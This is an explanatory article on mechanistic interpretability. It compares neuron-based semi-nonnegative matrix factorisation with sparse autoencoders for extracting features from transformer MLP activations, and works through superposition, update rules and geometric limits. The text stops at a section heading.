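# Neuron-based matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders: what each can express about the features of language models

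## Neurons, directions and subspaces in a language model

Neuron-based matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders are two ways of breaking the internal activity of a language model into parts that a person can name. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For every token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, whose meanings arise in training rather than being assigned in advance. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by these internal computations. Such explanations need units, which are parts of the activity that each stand for one concept, such as "Monday" or "plural subject". Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) uses weighted groups of the model's existing neurons as units, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of new directions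 from data. Understanding this difference requires a few facts about the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

### One transformer layer

A transformer keeps one running vector of length d for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers exchange information through it. It starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer then changes it twice, both times by addition:

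h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention block moves information between tokens. In "the keys to the cabinet are", it can carry the fact that "keys" is plural forward to the point where the model predicts the verb. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks only add to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that for a fixed input most of this step can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, so the additive description still holds.

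Inside the MLP, the computation runs in three steps. An input matrix W_K, with d_a rows, takes the dot product of each row k_i with the incoming vector h. A nonlinear function σ then acts on each of the d_a results separately and gives the values a_1, a_2, and so on. Finally an output matrix W_V turns these values back into a vector of length d. Written out by columns, the last step is a sum:

MLP output = W_V a = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_{d_a} v_{d_a}, with a_i = σ(k_i · h)

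Each a_i is the value of one neuron, v_i is that neuron's output vector, and the list a is the layer's MLP activations. The values change from token to token, but the output vectors are fixed after training. The MLP therefore adds a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors to the residual stream, plus a constant bias term in some models.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, d = 4,096 and d_a = 14,336. Each layer has 3.5 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, and the model has 458,752 neurons in all. Interpretability researchers often study the Llama-3.1-8B version. They have also often studied GPT-2 small, an older model with 12 layers, d = 768 and d_a = 3,072.

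Llama's MLP uses a gated nonlinearity, SwiGLU, in which each neuron's value is the product of two numbers, only one of which has gone through the nonlinear function. Gating changes how the model computes a_i but not how it sums over neurons. With gating, a neuron can take large positive or negative values, whereas with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a neuron is never negative.

### Three places where a concept might be

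The smallest candidate is a single neuron. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* by examining neurons' output vectors. A model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final residual stream by an embedding matrix. Multiplying a neuron's output vector v_i by the same matrix ranks tokens by how much more likely the neuron makes them when its value is positive. For one GPT-2 neuron, the top-ranked tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

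Geva and colleagues tested how common such neurons are by having graduate students look at the 30 top tokens of ten random neurons per layer and mark any pattern that at least four tokens shared. In GPT-2, the students matched 37% of the tokens to some concept, against 16% for random vectors of similar size. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The neurons are clearly more interpretable than random vectors, but the result is far from showing that each one represents a single clear concept. The percentages may be too low, since the students saw the tokens without any context. Some neurons also have a causal effect on the output, as amplifying the contributions of ten of them cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

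A direction is defined by weights w_1, w_2, …, w_n, one for each coordinate. Its strength in an activation x is the weighted sum w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n, and adding a multiple of w to x strengthens the concept it represents. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The usual example of a direction comes from word embeddings, where, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) recall in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" is then a gender direction, and there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to represent gender.

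The claim that models store concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version covers all concepts, and the weak version only some. Barez and colleagues count successful steering along single directions as support for the weak version, but they caution that it does not prove that a direction is the only form, or the whole, of what the model stores about a concept. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also store refusal in other forms or store more about it than this direction captures.

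Some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. A subspace of two or more dimensions contains every mixture of two or more independent directions, and a concept may occupy all of it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. Suppose the seven days sit at equal angles, with Monday at zero. Tuesday is then at about 51 degrees and Sunday at minus 51, so they share the same first coordinate, 0.62, and can only be distinguished by the second. The second coordinate alone gives some other pairs similar values. With both coordinates, moving ahead three days is a rotation.

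Any two directions span a plane, so Engels and colleagues need a test for when a plane forms a single unit. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently (as latitude and longitude might) or parts that never occur together (as dog breeds might). The weekday circle comes close to passing this test. It is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, but it needs two dimensions rather than one.

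### Where the axes mean something

A vector's individual coordinates are not always worth interpreting. In the residual stream, for example, each block takes its input and adds its output through matrices. If we rotated the whole stream by any rotation R, applying R to the matrices that write to it and the inverse of R to the matrices that read from it, the model would behave exactly as before but the stream would have different coordinates. Researchers say that such a space has no privileged basis. A concept can still be a direction in it, but the axes are no more likely than other directions to represent that concept.

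Rotating the MLP activations, by contrast, can change what the network computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, with two neurons, ReLU maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The result therefore depends on the choice of axes, which is why the MLP activations are said to have a privileged basis. In the toy-models paper, Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of such a space.

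The MLP output has length d, and the model adds it directly to the residual stream, so it shares the stream's arbitrary coordinates. Its coordinates are therefore not neurons in this sense, although earlier circuit studies used them as the baseline for judging learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to that choice in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and use the MLP activations instead.

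The argument from rotation shows that the residual axes need not mean anything. Yet in trained models some of them stand out, with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated why in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. The researchers trained versions with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These models learned essentially as well as the original, and their residual streams no longer had coordinates with extreme values. The researchers provisionally attribute the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the weights are stored. The special coordinates look like a by-product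 of training that the model does not need, whereas a ReLU network does depend on its neuron axes.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means, but a neuron may be polysemantic, responding to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron in a vision model that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, although no one has found a property that all three share. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an earlier study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

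The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al.) shows how this can be useful, using a small network trained to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, in directions that were no longer all orthogonal. A purely linear version of the network never stored more than two.

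The simplest arrangement in these experiments puts two features on one line, pointing in opposite directions, so that h = x_1 − x_2. If x_1 is 0.8 and x_2 is 0, then h is 0.8, and the network recovers both values correctly, since ReLU(h) is 0.8 and ReLU(−h) is 0. If x_1 is 0.8 and x_2 is 0.5, the network recovers 0.3 and 0 instead. How much this error matters depends on how often the features occur together. Two independent features that each appear on 1% of tokens occur together on about one in 200 of the tokens where either appears. Errors this rare can be an acceptable tradeoff for storing twice as many features.

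By the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 112 neurons have written to the residual stream for each of its dimensions, so the directions they write cannot all be orthogonal. Engels and colleagues extend the superposition hypothesis to the circular features they found by letting the overlapping units be small subspaces instead of single directions.

Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. If concepts outnumber neurons, and each concept has its own direction in the MLP activations, some neurons have to take part in several concepts. But if two neurons store just two concepts, one as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1), the directions are at right angles and do not interfere, yet each neuron's value still depends on both concepts. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise in trained networks even when features do not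 outnumber neurons, and they stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. In the toy-models paper, Elhage and colleagues demonstrate superposition in small networks on artificial data, and say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

### From neurons to learned directions

Chris Olah and colleagues set out the early programme in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on finding meaningful algorithms in the connections between neurons in image models. Geva's group applied the same unit of analysis, the neuron, to language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022) then gave a reason why this approach might fail. If models pack concepts into overlapping directions, studying single neurons will not separate them.

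In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes on real language models. These are classifiers that try to detect a property of the text from only a few neurons. Many of the neurons were polysemantic, but small combinations of them recovered concepts cleanly. One could conclude that the right unit is a group of neurons, but most of the field concluded that it should learn directions from scratch. The SAE, which rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, became the standard tool. By mid-2024, researchers were running SAEs on models with billions of parameters and extracting millions of features.

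Some researchers have since returned to neuron-based methods. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, object that SAE training is not explicitly tied to the model's computations. Their SNMF features are lists of weights z over the neurons of one MLP. Summing over the neurons converts each list into a direction in the residual stream, f = W_V z. Arora and colleagues question the belief that neurons are a poor basis for tracing a model's computations, and researchers again disagree about how polysemantic neurons are.

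Neurons are the coordinates of the MLP activations, so every direction in that space is a weighted sum of the 14,336 neurons. Describing a concept through neurons is therefore informative only when a small group is enough. The residual stream contains the outputs of the embedding and the attention blocks as well as those of the MLPs. Do groups of neurons miss concepts that learned directions would find, or the reverse?

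## How the two methods build their features

SNMF and the SAE both rebuild each recorded activation as a weighted sum of features. They differ in which numbers must be mostly zero and in how they find the weights for a given token.

### Factoring a matrix of neuron values

Shafran and colleagues run a model over a set of sentences and record the MLP activations of one layer at every token. The activations form a matrix A with d_a rows (one per neuron) and n columns (one per token). To get the sentences, they sampled 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. For Llama-3.1-8B, A has 14,336 rows and, if the sentences average 20 tokens, about 4,000 columns.

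SNMF looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ ZY

Z has d_a rows and k columns, and each column is a factor, a list of weights over the neurons. Y has k rows and n columns, and none of its entries may be negative. For token j, the equation reads

a_j ≈ y_1j z_1 + y_2j z_2 + … + y_kj z_k

The researcher picks k in advance. Shafran and colleagues used 100, 200, 300 and 400.

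The restriction on Y comes from nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF), which *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) applied to images of faces and to encyclopedia text. In NMF the data and both factor matrices are nonnegative, so no feature can cancel what another has added. The features therefore tend to be parts that add up to the whole, such as a nose or an eye in a picture of a face.

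Suppose, for example, that three neurons have the values (1, 1, 0) on text about Monday and (1, 0, 1) on text about Tuesday. If coefficients can have either sign, two factors can rebuild both exactly, an average, (1, 0.5, 0.5), and a contrast, (0, 0.5, −0.5). Monday is the average plus the contrast, and Tuesday is the average minus the contrast, so the contrast stands for neither day. If coefficients must be nonnegative, the contrast can't be subtracted and doesn't help build Tuesday. The factors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), one for each day, still work.

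In many models, MLP activations contain negative values, so ordinary NMF does not apply. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, introduced the "semi" version, which keeps the coefficients nonnegative but lets the data and the factors have any sign. They motivate it from k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to one of k groups and represents it by the group's average. In matrix form, k-means is also A ≈ ZY, with the averages in Z and a single 1 in each column of Y. Letting the entries of Y be any nonnegative numbers allows a token to belong to several groups to different degrees, and generally makes the approximation closer.

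The argument for additive parts is weaker for semi-NMF. Coefficients cannot subtract, but factors can contain negative neuron weights, so two factors can still cancel each other at a particular neuron. In the weekday example, the factors (1, 2, −1) and (1, −1, 2) also rebuild both days exactly, with coefficients of 2/3 and 1/3 for Monday and the reverse for Tuesday, although neither factor resembles a day. Similarly, in a small numerical example from Ding and colleagues, the semi-NMF factors lay at a distance of 0.53 from the k-means averages, compared with 0.08 for a stricter variant in which each factor must be a weighted average of data points. They report that even ordinary NMF often produces parts but is not guaranteed to. Shafran and colleagues also require each factor to use few neurons, which helps by favouring (1, 1, 0) over (1, 2, −1).

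### The updates

Finding the best Z and Y together is hard, but finding either one with the other fixed is much easier, so the algorithm alternates. It begins with random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1 for Y and normally distributed for Z. (This is the appendix's account. The main text of the paper has the two the other way round, which would start Y off with negative entries.)

With Y fixed, the squared error is an ordinary least-squares problem in Z and has an exact solution:

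Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The small constant λ keeps the inverse numerically stable. The matrix to invert is only k by k, so this step takes little compute even with 14,336 neurons.

With Z fixed, least squares would give some negative entries in Y. Ding and colleagues therefore multiply each entry by a factor that can never be negative:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

Here [M]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix M and replaces the others with zero, [M]₋ does the same for the absolute values of the negative entries, and ⊙, the division and the square root all act entry by entry. The gradient of the error with respect to Y is proportional to ZᵀZY − ZᵀA, which equals the denominator minus the numerator. An entry of Y therefore grows when raising it would reduce the error, because the numerator is then larger, and shrinks when raising it would increase the error. It stops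 changing when the numerator and denominator are equal or when it reaches zero.

For one factor z of length 1 and one token whose dot product with z is 2, the rule becomes y ← √(2y). Starting from y = 1, the updates give 1.41, 1.68, 1.83 and so on, approaching the least-squares answer of 2. If the dot product is −2, the numerator is zero and the first update sets y to 0, the best value the constraint allows.

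An entry that is exactly zero stays zero under this rule, so when Ding and colleagues start from k-means, whose coefficients are mostly zeros, they first add 0.2 to every entry. They prove that neither update raises the error, although the procedure may settle in a local minimum. In Shafran and colleagues' runs on Llama-3.1-8B, convergence took about 3,300 iterations on average from a random start and about 1,500 from k-means. The two starts produced features that scored similarly in their tests.

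Neither update makes the factors sparse, so Shafran and colleagues add a "winner-take-all" step from earlier work on sparse NMF. At each training step they keep the largest p% of the entries in every column of Z, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. They use p = 1 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and p = 5 for the smaller GPT-2. The factors therefore have similar sizes, about 143 neurons in Llama and 154 in GPT-2 small. On Llama they tried 1%, 5% and 10%, and 1% gave slightly better steering and about equal detection. The convergence guarantee no longer holds with this step, because Ding and colleagues' proof covers only the two updates, and setting 99% of a factor's weights to zero after an update can increase the error.

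### What a factor comes with

Once training ends, f = W_V z gives each factor its direction in the residual stream. Because the output matrix is linear, the same coefficients carry over:

MLP output = W_V a_j ≈ y_1j f_1 + y_2j f_2 + … + y_kj f_k

A factorisation of the neurons' activations is thus also a factorisation of the layer's output, apart from any bias term. To steer a model with a factor, one adds a multiple of f to the residual stream.

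Each factor also has a row of Y, with one entry for each token in the training text. The largest entries show where the factor was most active, and Shafran and colleagues give the passages containing those tokens to GPT-4o-mini to label the factor. One Llama factor has its top entries on forms of "resonate", and another on verbs such as "enacted", "establishing" and "implement".

They call this record a fundamental advantage over SAEs, because Y shows which tokens contributed to the creation of a feature. The advantage is partly one of convenience, since anyone can run an SAE over its training text and list the tokens that activate a latent most. But the closed-form update does give SNMF a more exact link. Leaving aside λ and the deletion of small weights, every factor is a weighted sum of the training activations, with weights computed from Y alone. If two factors are rarely active on the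 same tokens, YYᵀ is close to diagonal and the formula reduces to

z_i ≈ (y_i1 a_1 + y_i2 a_2 + … + y_in a_n) / (y_i1² + y_i2² + … + y_in²)

In that case the factor is an average over the tokens that use it, weighted by how much they use it. If factors often occur together, some weights become negative and the top entries of Y explain the factor less completely.

Y covers only the tokens that were in A. SNMF learns no function from a new activation to its coefficients, so Shafran and colleagues score new text by cosine similarity, the dot product of the factor with the token's MLP activations after dividing each by its length:

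score = (z · a) / (‖z‖ ‖a‖)

A sentence's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. The score uses cosine rather than a plain dot product because the dot product also grows with the overall size of the activations, which varies between sentences and between the methods being compared.

This score can differ from the coefficient the token would have had in Y, because it is computed from one factor at a time. With the weekday factors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), a Monday token scores 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second, because the two factors share a neuron. Its coefficients in the factorisation would be 1 and 0. Holding Z fixed and running the update for Y on the new column recovers these coefficients for new text, but takes many iterations per token.

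Shafran and colleagues also apply the method to its own output. They factor the matrix Z from a 400-factor run into 200 broader factors, then factor those into 100, and those into 50. They then adjust all the levels together by gradient descent so that their product stays close to A. Each intermediate Y records which narrow factors make up a broad one, much as the first Y records which factors make up a token.

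### Learning a dictionary

The two methods have a common precursor. In 2021, Yun and colleagues factorised the hidden states of BERT, an earlier language model, using dictionary entries of either sign and nonnegative coefficients. Barez and colleagues describe this approach as close to semi-NMF. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues call their own SAE similar to Yun and colleagues' approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Other researchers had used NMF on image networks, where it isolated parts such as eyes and noses.

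An SAE is one method for sparse coding, an older problem in signal processing. The task is to write each data vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary when neither the dictionary nor the combinations are known beforehand. Classical algorithms search for the best combination separately for every input, which is too slow for the activations of a modern language model. An SAE instead uses a small trained network, the encoder, to predict the coefficients of each combination in one pass.

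Let x be an activation vector of length d_in, taken from any chosen place in the model. An SAE with m latents computes

c = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec c = c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + … + c_m d_m

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc is the direction that one latent reads from x. The latent's value c_i is the dot product of this row with x, plus a bias, with negative results set to zero. A negative bias acts as a threshold, so a weak match leaves the latent off. Column d_i of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂, scaled by c_i. Some SAEs also add a constant vector to the reconstruction.

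Cunningham and colleagues tie the encoder and decoder matrices, so each latent writes the same direction it reads. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the direction that defines it, and tying also halves the memory needed. Tying did no harm on the residual stream, but they saw some loss of performance on MLP data. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder matrices, a latent can read one direction and write another.

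Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_m)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most of them to zero. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but gradient descent could not minimise this count because it does not change when a value changes slightly.

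An SAE could halve every c_i and double every d_i, which would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or turning off any latents. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder column at 1.

Even with the safeguard, the penalty makes the latents' values too small. Suppose x contains one feature with strength s, and a single latent with value c, whose direction exactly matches the feature's. The loss is (s − c)² + λc, which is smallest at c = s − λ/2. The latent therefore underestimates the feature's strength by λ/2 whenever it is active, a bias known as shrinkage. With s = 1 and λ = 0.4, the latent's value is 0.8.

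Several newer designs avoid this by controlling the number of active latents directly:

- A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values for each token and sets the others to zero. Barez and colleagues give a common range of 32 to 150 for K.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, with an average of K per token, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.
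- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and passes on the full value whenever it exceeds the threshold. The jump has no useful gradient, so training relies on an approximate one.

The width m is usually several times d_in, which makes the dictionary overcomplete. For the residual stream, Barez and colleagues list ratios of 2 to 4 in early layers, 4 to 8 in the middle and 8 to 16 in late layers. At a ratio of 8, an SAE on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 latents and about 268 million weights. Public collections such as Llama Scope and Gemma Scope offer dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents for individual layers. Training these dictionaries takes far more text than SNMF has used. Even for a 410-million-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries on about 7 million activations in one experiment.

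A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs x exactly. The difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error, and a stronger sparsity penalty makes it larger. To find out whether the missing part matters, researchers put x̂ into the model in place of x and measure how much the predictions change. When Cunningham and colleagues edited latents to make the model's output match a target, they could not get as close with dictionaries that had a heavier penalty, however many latents they edited. SNMF also leaves an error, A − ZY, which can be large because there are only 100 factors for 14,336 neurons.

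The encoder also introduces error. It computes each latent from a single dot product and a threshold, regardless of whether another latent already accounts for the same part of x. A search that weighs the latents against each other can find a sparser combination from the same dictionary, so the encoder, though faster, may miss the best solution.

### A common misstatement, and the real differences

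People sometimes contrast the methods by saying that SNMF features are combinations of neurons and SAE features are not. Whether this is true depends on where the SAE gets its data. Researchers train SAEs at three places around the MLP:

When an SAE is trained on MLP activations, the vector x is the list of neuron values. Each decoder column then has one weight per neuron, like a column of Z, and W_V maps both to the residual stream in the same way. Shafran and colleagues trained such SAEs as a baseline and used the same formula for both methods.

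When an SAE is trained on the MLP output, each latent's direction is a vector with d entries in the space that the neurons write to. Many combinations of neurons could produce the same direction, because the layer has more neurons than its output has dimensions, and the SAE does not specify which combination. Shafran and colleagues' comparisons use Llama Scope and Gemma Scope SAEs of this kind.

When a sparse autoencoder is trained on the residual stream, a latent may represent something that an attention block or an earlier layer added, and the current layer's neurons may not have contributed to it.

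An SAE on MLP activations therefore also produces linear combinations of neurons. Its loss penalises active latents but not the number of nonzero weights in a decoder column, so a latent may spread over all 14,336 neurons. SNMF, by contrast, builds each factor from about 143 neurons but does not limit how many factors a token uses.

Without such a rule, the coefficients may not be sparse. On seven datasets of documents, log messages and physical measurements, Ding and colleagues found that between 82% and 99.9% of the semi-NMF coefficients were nonzero. Their factorisations had 2 to 20 factors and no winner-take-all step, so these percentages may not carry over to language models. They still show that requiring coefficients to be nonnegative does not ensure that each data point is described by only a few factors.

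Both methods also use nonnegative coefficients. If we collect many activations as the columns of a matrix X and the corresponding latent values as the columns of C, an SAE with ReLU computes X ≈ W_dec C, where C is nonnegative and the entries of W_dec can have either sign. This has the same form as semi-NMF, but the SAE adds a penalty on C and requires the encoder to compute C.

| | SNMF, as Shafran and colleagues use it | SAE |
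|---|---|---|
| Site | MLP activations | MLP activations, MLP output or residual stream |
| A feature is | a column of Z, with weights on neurons | a decoder column, with weights on the coordinates of the site |
| Sparse over neurons | yes, 1% of weights nonzero (5% in GPT-2) | no such constraint |
| Sparse over active features | no such constraint | yes, by an L1 penalty, TopK or a threshold |
| Sign of coefficients | nonnegative | nonnegative with ReLU |
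| Number of features | 100 to 400 in the main comparisons | tens of thousands in public SAEs |
| Coefficients for new text | no encoder; cosine similarity as a substitute | one pass through the encoder |
| Training text | 200 short sentences | millions of activations or more |

Some of these differences are choices that could change. Shafran and colleagues kept k below 500 in their benchmarks because larger factorisations need more engineering, and they leave open whether the method works with thousands of factors. One could train an encoder to approximate Y, or add a penalty on dense decoder columns to an SAE. A comparison between 100 SNMF factors and a public SAE varies the site, width, data and both kinds of sparsity at once, so it cannot show on its own which one causes a difference in quality.

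The baseline SAEs on MLP activations remove several of these confounds, with 100 latents and the same 200 sentences as SNMF. But these conditions are far from usual for an SAE, whose dictionary is normally overcomplete. Here it has 100 entries for 14,336 neurons. Shafran and colleagues also report that training was unstable with so little data. Weak penalties left latents active on too many tokens, while strong ones left many latents that never activated. The researchers trained 252 SAEs across layers and settings to select usable ones.

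The number of factors also affects how much their neuron groups can overlap. In Llama, 100 factors of 143 neurons each would use 14,300 neurons if they shared none, which is almost the whole layer. With 400 factors, the average neuron has to belong to about four of them. Limiting each factor to a few neurons therefore does not give each neuron a single meaning.

The sparsity of Z restricts SNMF to MLP activations more than the choice of k or the lack of an encoder does. Keeping the largest 1% of the weights makes sense only in a privileged basis, which MLP activations have. In the residual stream, the factors would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. An SAE's penalty applies to its latents, not to the coordinates of x, so its loss does not change when the data, encoder and decoder are rotated together.

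## Evidence from geometry: what each method can and cannot express in principle

We can use linear algebra to work out some of what groups of neurons can miss, without running an experiment. These derivations show what a method could represent, but not what it will find in a real model.

### Every direction is a combination of neurons

The output matrix W_V has d rows and d_a columns (4,096 and 14,336 in Llama-3.1-8B). Suppose W_V has rank d, meaning that its columns span all d dimensions of the residual stream. Then every direction f equals W_V z for some list of neuron weights z. There are infinitely many such lists, because adding to z any vector in the null space of W_V (the set of vectors that W_V maps to zero) gives another solution. The null space has d_a − d dimensions, or 10,240 in Llama-3.1-8B.

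The claim that some concepts exist "only as directions" can only mean that no small combination of neurons produces them. Any direction needs at most 4,096 neurons, since that many independent columns span the residual stream, but an SNMF factor in Llama has only 143. Each group of 143 neurons can produce exactly only the directions in a subspace of at most 143 dimensions. All these subspaces together take up no volume in the full space, just as a finite number of lines takes up no area on a sheet of paper.

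A near match might be good enough for labelling or steering, so it also matters how closely a small group of neurons can approximate a direction. On average, a given group's subspace contains 143/4,096, or 3.5%, of the squared length of a random direction. The probability that a given group reaches a cosine of 0.65 with the random direction is less than 1 in 10³⁶³. There are about 3 × 10³⁴⁶ possible groups, so the chance that any of them gets this close is still negligible. This limit holds whatever the neurons' output vectors are.

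However, concepts are not random directions. If a layer writes "Monday" by activating 100 neurons, the direction it writes belongs to the thin set by construction. The 1% rule in SNMF therefore relies on layers writing their concepts with few neurons, and only experiments can show how often they do. A direction that comes from an attention block may not belong to the thin set. One can still solve W_V z = f for it, but the solution gives neurons that could write the direction, even though the attention block actually wrote it.

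### One output from several patterns of neurons

Suppose three neurons write the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) to a residual stream with two dimensions. Neurons 1 and 2, each with a value of 1, together write (1, 1), and so does neuron 3 alone with a value of −1. The pattern (1, 1, 1) writes nothing, because the three vectors cancel, so any multiple of it can be added to a solution. The full set of solutions is therefore (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for any number t. The pseudoinverse, the usual formula for picking one, gives the shortest, (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), which uses all three neurons although one would be enough.

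Now suppose that the activations are (1, 1, 0) on some tokens and (0, 0, −1) on others, which is possible in a gated MLP. The MLP output is (1, 1) in both cases, so an SAE trained on the output cannot distinguish these tokens, however many latents it has. SNMF works on the activations and can give each pattern its own factor. Later layers cannot use this layer's output to distinguish the tokens either, since the neurons affect them only through W_V. Here SNMF adds information about how the layer produces its output, such as which inputs trigger which neurons.

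The drawback of this extra information is that SNMF minimises the squared error over all neuron values, including activity in the null space, such as (1, 1, 1) in the example. A factor could therefore account for much of the activations and have a clear label from its top tokens, yet have a direction f = W_V z that is close to zero, so that it would detect a concept but could not steer the model. In Llama, the null space makes up 71% of the dimensions of the MLP activations, although its share of the actual activity could be much smaller or larger. Comparing the length of W_V z with the length of z would reveal such factors.

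An SAE trained on MLP activations has the same advantage and the same problem, because both come from where in the model the method is applied, not from how either method builds its features.

### Content from other parts of the model

The choice of site also determines which parts of the model contribute to the data. At the end of Llama's last layer, the residual stream is a sum of 65 terms: the embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs. SNMF on one layer's activations factorises only one of these terms. When an attention block carries a fact to a later token, such as that "keys" is plural, SNMF can detect this only if neurons in the chosen layer respond to it. The factor's direction f is then what those neurons write in response, which may differ from what the attention block wrote. If a later attention block reads the information directly and no MLP neuron responds to it, SNMF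 will miss it in every layer.

An SAE on the residual stream can represent such content, but its latents do not identify the source. If an attention block and an MLP each add 0.5 along some direction, the stream is the same as if one block had added 1. If one layer adds a vector and a later layer subtracts it, an SAE trained on the stream after both layers cannot detect either change, whereas SNMF on each layer could find both patterns.

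A researcher can recover some of this information afterwards. The value of a latent before its nonlinearity is a dot product with a sum, plus a bias, so it can be split into one dot product per term to show how much each block contributed on a given token. An MLP's contribution can be split among its neurons in the same way. An SNMF factor includes the neurons from the start, whereas a residual SAE requires this second analysis, which may involve many neurons.

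### How little nonnegative coefficients rule out

A matrix factorisation without constraints never has a unique answer. *Deep Matrix Factorizations* (De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert, 2020) explains that any invertible matrix Q can be inserted between the two factor matrices, together with its inverse. For SNMF, this means replacing Z with ZQ and Y with Q⁻¹Y. The product stays the same, but the features change and will usually have a different interpretation.

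SNMF's nonnegative coefficients exclude many choices of Q. But Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove that any factorisation with k features and coefficients of either sign becomes semi-nonnegative after adding one feature, equal to minus the sum of the others. The k + 1 features then sum to zero, so raising all of a token's coefficients by the same amount does not change its reconstruction, and a large enough increase makes them all nonnegative.

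In the weekday example, the average (1, 0.5, 0.5) and the contrast (0, 0.5, −0.5) failed on their own because expressing Tuesday required a negative amount of the contrast. With the third feature from the theorem, (−1, −1, 0), Tuesday is twice the average plus the new feature, and Monday is still the average plus the contrast. All the coefficients are nonnegative, and none of the three features stands for a day.

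The best semi-NMF with k factors therefore fits the data at least as well as the best unconstrained factorisation with k − 1, so a good fit is weak evidence that the factors are meaningful parts. Gillis and Kumar also show that the extra factor is unnecessary for an exact fit when some direction has a positive dot product with every nonzero data vector. Gated activations may not meet this condition, but ReLU activations always do, because the sum of the neuron values is positive on any token where a neuron is active.

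The limit on neurons constrains SNMF more than nonnegativity does. A vector equal to minus the sum of 100 factors, each with 143 neurons, could involve almost every neuron in the layer, and the winner-take-all step would delete nearly all of its entries. In the runs by Shafran and colleagues, the neuron limit therefore blocks a family of arbitrary solutions that nonnegativity alone would allow.

### Five concepts in a plane

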